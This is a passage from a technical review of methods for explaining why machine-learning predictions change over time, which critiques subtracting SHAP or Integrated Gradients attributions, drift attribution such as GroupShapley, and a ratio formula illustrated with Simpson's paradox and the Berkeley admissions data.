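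A more complicated loan example replaced salary with education level in the rules and kept age. For a random forest, the importance of salary fell by 0.221 and that of education rose by 0.304, as expected. But the importance of age also rose, by 0.134, although its role in the rules had not changed. The importance of commission fell by 0.071 although neither rule used it, because commission depends on salary. Muschalik and colleagues warn that such changes should be interpreted with caution unless the models are accurate, and that a feature's importance can change because the rule for another feature changed.

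Their procedure also measures each model on its own batch, so the data change along with the model. If every applicant in the new batch had the same salary, shuffling salaries would do nothing, and salary's importance would drop to zero even if the model had stayed the same. The software already stores the old model, so it could measure both models on the same batch before subtracting.

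## Applied studies: how practitioners compare attributions over time

Six applied studies from 2021 to 2026 tried to explain what drove a change. Two subtract attributions, three attribute the change directly, using an earlier period as the baseline, and one shows separate explanations side by side.

### Subtracting contributions

*Why did the prediction change?* (Wang, 2024), an MIT master's thesis, describes software that predicts early brake pad failures in wind turbines and explains changes in the predictions. These failures can stop a turbine, and sending technicians up to check the pads is risky and expensive. The models are ensembles of decision trees that use 318 features. An engineer picks a turbine and two dates, and the software subtracts the SHAP contributions for the first date from those for the second. By default, it lists the largest changes first.

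In Wang's example, the predicted probability of failure fell from 17.3% to 11.8% between 10 and 30 January 2020. The three largest changes in contribution were:

- +0.302 for the variability of the brake's hydraulic pressure (from −0.259 to 0.043);
- −0.265 for the electricity lost during stoppages (from 0.035 to −0.230);
- +0.252 for a vibration reading (from −0.189 to 0.063).

These add up to +0.289. If positive numbers mean a higher risk, as the interface's labels suggest, the three features at the top of the list together indicate a rise in risk, although the prediction fell. The other 315 features must have outweighed these three. The thesis does not state whether the contributions are in probability or log-odds, so an engineer cannot tell how 0.289 compares with a fall of 5.5 percentage points.

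Wang wants to know which changes between the two dates moved the prediction, but subtracting the attributions shows how each feature's contribution changed. A feature's contribution can change even when its value doesn't, because it can depend on other features. In the thesis's example, being near the bay may add less to a house's predicted price if the area is prone to flooding. The interface partly addresses this by showing each feature's value on both dates, so an engineer who sees that a contribution changed but the value didn't can conclude that the feature did not drive the change in the prediction.

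Two other screens compare models trained to predict different numbers of days ahead. On one, all seven models use the same record, so any difference comes from the models. For the same turbine on 10 January, the predicted probability of failure was 11.6% five days ahead and 43.9% ten days ahead. On the other screen, both the record and the model change, so subtracting contributions would mix the two effects.

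Analysts who monitor the turbines gave feedback on prototypes, but the thesis reports no results from users. Wang acknowledges that the explanations have not yet gone through a thorough case study with the analysts.

Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability*, subtract attributions to find which features shifted when a data stream changed abruptly. They use subtraction only as a comparison for the explanations that come with their detector. The detector projects the data from before and after the change onto many random directions and measures how far apart the projections are. Because it does not use attributions, its good detection results are not evidence for subtraction.

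The researchers drew samples with 10 or 20 independent, normally distributed features and then shifted some of the features by 2 on average, so the correct explanation was known. They trained a network to tell the samples apart and took the absolute difference between its attributions before and after the shift. They scored each explanation by its cosine similarity with the correct one, which equals 1 when the two are proportional. When one of ten features had shifted, subtraction with Integrated Gradients scored 0.991 and the detector's own explanation scored 0.961. When nine had shifted, subtraction scored 0.893 and the detector's explanation scored 0.998.

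The test appears to use the sizes of the shifts as its true answer, but attributions divide the change in the network's output, so the lower score does not show that subtraction divided the change badly. Suppose two features shift by 1 and 3. The log-odds of the best possible classifier give them weights of 1 and 3, so they contribute 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 9 to the rise in log-odds. This correct division scores only 0.978 against the shifts. With nine shifts like those in the experiment, a correct division would score about 0.96 and equal credit for all ten features would score about 0.86, which places the 0.893 between the two.

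### An earlier period as the baseline

GroupShapley and GroupIG, developed by Shanbhag and colleagues, compare one sample with another and are meant to identify which features and which groups of cases made a model's predictions drift. Direct attribution can identify these once the analyst has made two further choices.

The credit each feature gets depends on how the analyst measures drift. For the model x − y, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 2) changes the prediction by −1. If drift is the difference in average predictions, x gets a credit of 1 and y gets −2. The Wasserstein-1 distance instead averages the absolute gaps between the two sorted lists of predictions, so the drift is 1, and GroupShapley gives x nothing and y the whole amount. This explanation is shorter because only one feature gets credit, but it doesn't show that x raised the prediction while y lowered it.

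The other choice is which earlier case to pair with each later one. Shanbhag and colleagues give an example with the model xz + y + z and three cases in each sample:

| Case | Earlier (x, y, z) | Earlier prediction | Later (x, y, z) | Later prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (3, 1, 2) | 9 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 2) | 8 | (1, 2, 3) | 8 |
| 3 | (3, 3, 3) | 15 | (2, 3, 1) | 6 |

Each feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both samples, but the average prediction falls by 1 because the values are combined differently. If we pair the cases as listed, x and z each get a Shapley attribution of −½. If we swap the first two cases in the later sample, x gets 0 and z gets −1. We can pair a patient's later record with her earlier one, but two groups of loan applicants have no natural pairing. Shanbhag and colleagues suggest matching cases by the rank of their predictions, or averaging over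 all pairings.

In *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022) explain changes in the average number of advertisements that a search engine matches to each query. They fit a model of how this average depends on advertising demand and query volume in about 250 categories. They then apply Baseline Shapley, using the same weekday a week earlier as the baseline and holding the model's error at its later value.

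Suppose the model predicts 10 for the earlier inputs and 13 for the later ones, while the true values are 10.5 and 12.8. The credits sum to 3, but the metric rose by only 2.3. The −0.7 difference is the change in the model's error, so the credits, like DeltaSHAP's, need not add up to the observed change. In the study's data, the sum of the credits and the observed change differed by less than 0.1% every day.

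On 4 December 2021, the metric was about 1% higher than a week before. Changes in advertising demand contributed +6.5% and changes in query volume −5.6%. The largest negative contribution, −1.7%, came from query volume in "Hobbies & Leisure". In the logs, over 70% of that category's extra queries were about cheetahs, and 4 December is International Cheetah Day. These queries lowered the average because the category had few matching advertisements per query. The logs are evidence that the surge was real, but they can't be used to check whether it lowered the metric by 1.7%.

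### A formula for ratios

In *Explaining the "Why"*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also attribute changes directly, for any measure that an analyst can compute from data. For a linear measure, each component's credit is again its weight times its change. Ratios, such as the share of requests that a service handles successfully, are harder because a ratio is 0/0 when both the successes and the requests are zero, so subtracting attributions cannot use the customary baseline of zeros.

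Let S and N be the earlier numbers of successes and requests over all data centres, and S′ and N′ the later ones. Applying Integrated Gradients from the earlier numbers to the later ones gives each data centre two credits:

- for successes: (change in its successes) × ln(N′/N) / (N′ − N);
- for requests: −(change in its requests) × [ S/(N N′) + (S′ − S)/(N′ − N)² × (ln(N′/N) + N/N′ − 1) ].

In the paper's example, the success rate fell by 4.8 percentage points, from 50/70 to 100/150, although it rose in both data centres. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Each extra success is worth ln(150/70)/80, or 0.95 points, and each extra request costs 0.65 points:

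| | Earlier | Later | Credit for successes | Credit for requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First data centre | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 | +4.8 | 0 |
| Second data centre | 10 of 20 | 55 of 100 | +42.9 | −52.4 |
| Both | 50 of 70 | 100 of 150 | +47.6 | −52.4 |

The Shapley value, which Zhou and colleagues also offer, gives +52.4 for successes and −57.1 for requests. The two methods' attributions differ by about as much as the change they explain. The straight-line method has an advantage here because the Shapley value also evaluates 100 successes out of 70 requests, a success rate of 143%.

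Both lists are hard to interpret, since the second data centre had more successes largely because it had more requests. We could instead describe the same data by each centre's success rate and its share of the traffic. Averaged over the two orders, better success rates then contribute +7.6 points and the shift of traffic to the weaker centre contributes −12.4. The shift outweighs the improvement, which explains the paradox.

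Zhou and colleagues also apply their formula to admissions at Berkeley in 1973, using male applicants as the baseline for female applicants. Women's overall admission rate was 14.2 percentage points lower than men's. The formula attributes the largest share of this gap, −6.8 points, to Department A, although the department admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male applicants. Zhou and colleagues warn that a reader could mistake this for bias in the department. The attribution is negative because far more men than women applied there, which led to far more men being admitted.

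The paper's simplified formula for an unchanged total number of requests contains an error. As N′ approaches N, the amount each request lowers the success rate approaches the average of S and S′, divided by N², but the printed formula uses S′ instead of the average. Suppose 10 of 100 requests move from one data centre to another while successes rise from 60 to 80. The correct credits for the requests are +7 and −7 percentage points, but the printed formula gives +8 and −8. Both pairs sum to zero, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

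### Explanations shown side by side

Nguyen and Guilloux (2026), in *DynSurvX*, explain the predictions of a model that updates its estimate of how long a patient will survive as new measurements arrive. They consider it essential to understand which factors drive the updates. Their method computes new Shapley values at each prediction time, first for a measurement's whole history and then for shorter intervals within the most influential histories. It displays the results for successive times without subtracting them, so it uses none of the four procedures and leaves any comparison to the reader.

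That comparison can mislead because the method reports each feature's share of the total absolute attribution. These shares stay the same if every contribution doubles. They also omit the sign, so a measurement that went from lengthening expected survival to shortening it could look unchanged.

The predicted quantity also changes between visits, because the main experiments explain expected remaining survival up to a fixed horizon. If the horizon is year 10, a patient who is certain to reach it has 8 years left at year 2 and 6 at year 4, and no measurement caused that fall. The displays therefore show which measurements matter at each visit, but not how their contributions changed or how much they contributed to the change in the prediction.

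Nguyen and Guilloux compared their scores with theoretical ones on simulated patients. Agreement was closest for the most accurate of three survival models. But the theoretical scores depend on the coefficients of the simulated process and not on a patient's readings, so they cannot be used to check whether the method correctly explains a change between two visits. The study's firmest result is that the method needed 41–80% less computation than an earlier one, WindowSHAP. This reduction helps when software must explain every update.

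### Finding the cause without dividing the change

An engineer looking for a fault mainly needs the right feature at the top of the list. If two features contributed 8 and 2 points to a change, attribution scores of 6 and 4 would still rank the main one first. Most of the tests in these studies check only whether the right feature ranks first.

To test GroupShapley, Shanbhag and colleagues simulated a salary model and a software bug. On the second of three days, the bug changed "Springfield" to "springfield", so the model treated everyone as living in the other town. GroupShapley correctly gave location the most credit that day. Another method, which trains a classifier to tell the samples apart, also detected the bug at first. But when years of experience also drifted, it gave the credit to that feature, although experience hardly affects the predicted salary. This is good evidence that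 we should explain changes in the model's predictions and not just changes in the data. However, the salary formula is linear, so the test could not show that direct attribution is better than subtraction.

Sharma and colleagues changed two of ten simulated categories and checked whether their method ranked the more influential one first. It did so almost every time for advertising demand and in 70–80% of runs for query volume, while no rival method exceeded 50%. Part of this lead arose because the rival Shapley methods relied on a less accurate model of the metric.

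Zhou and colleagues put their credits into five existing programs that search for the causes of faults, and tested the programs on 135 real incidents at a video service. The F1 score, which combines the share of reported causes that are correct with the share of true causes found, rose from 0.04 to 0.37 for the program that improved most and from 0.403 to 0.415 for the one that was already best. Experts confirmed the causes of the incidents, but the correct division of the change is unknown. The paper tests the amounts in a simulation, where the error shrank towards zero as the reference sample grew. The simulated measure is a plain sum, so the simulation tests only how well the software estimates an average.

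Jacob and colleagues provide the clearest case of a method succeeding even though some of its scores were wrong. They shifted 10 of 50 features, used their method to select the 10 most important, and removed those from the data. With the smallest shifts, only 68% of the selected features had shifted, yet after their removal an independent detector no longer found the change in any run. The result was the same when 95% of the selected features had shifted.

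A stricter test would change a single input of a model with strong interactions, because the whole change in the prediction must then be attributed to that input. Jacob and colleagues came closest in their runs with one shifted feature, where subtracting attributions scored at least 0.98 with all three attribution methods. But their features were independent, so the best classifier's log-odds are additive and subtraction should succeed anyway.
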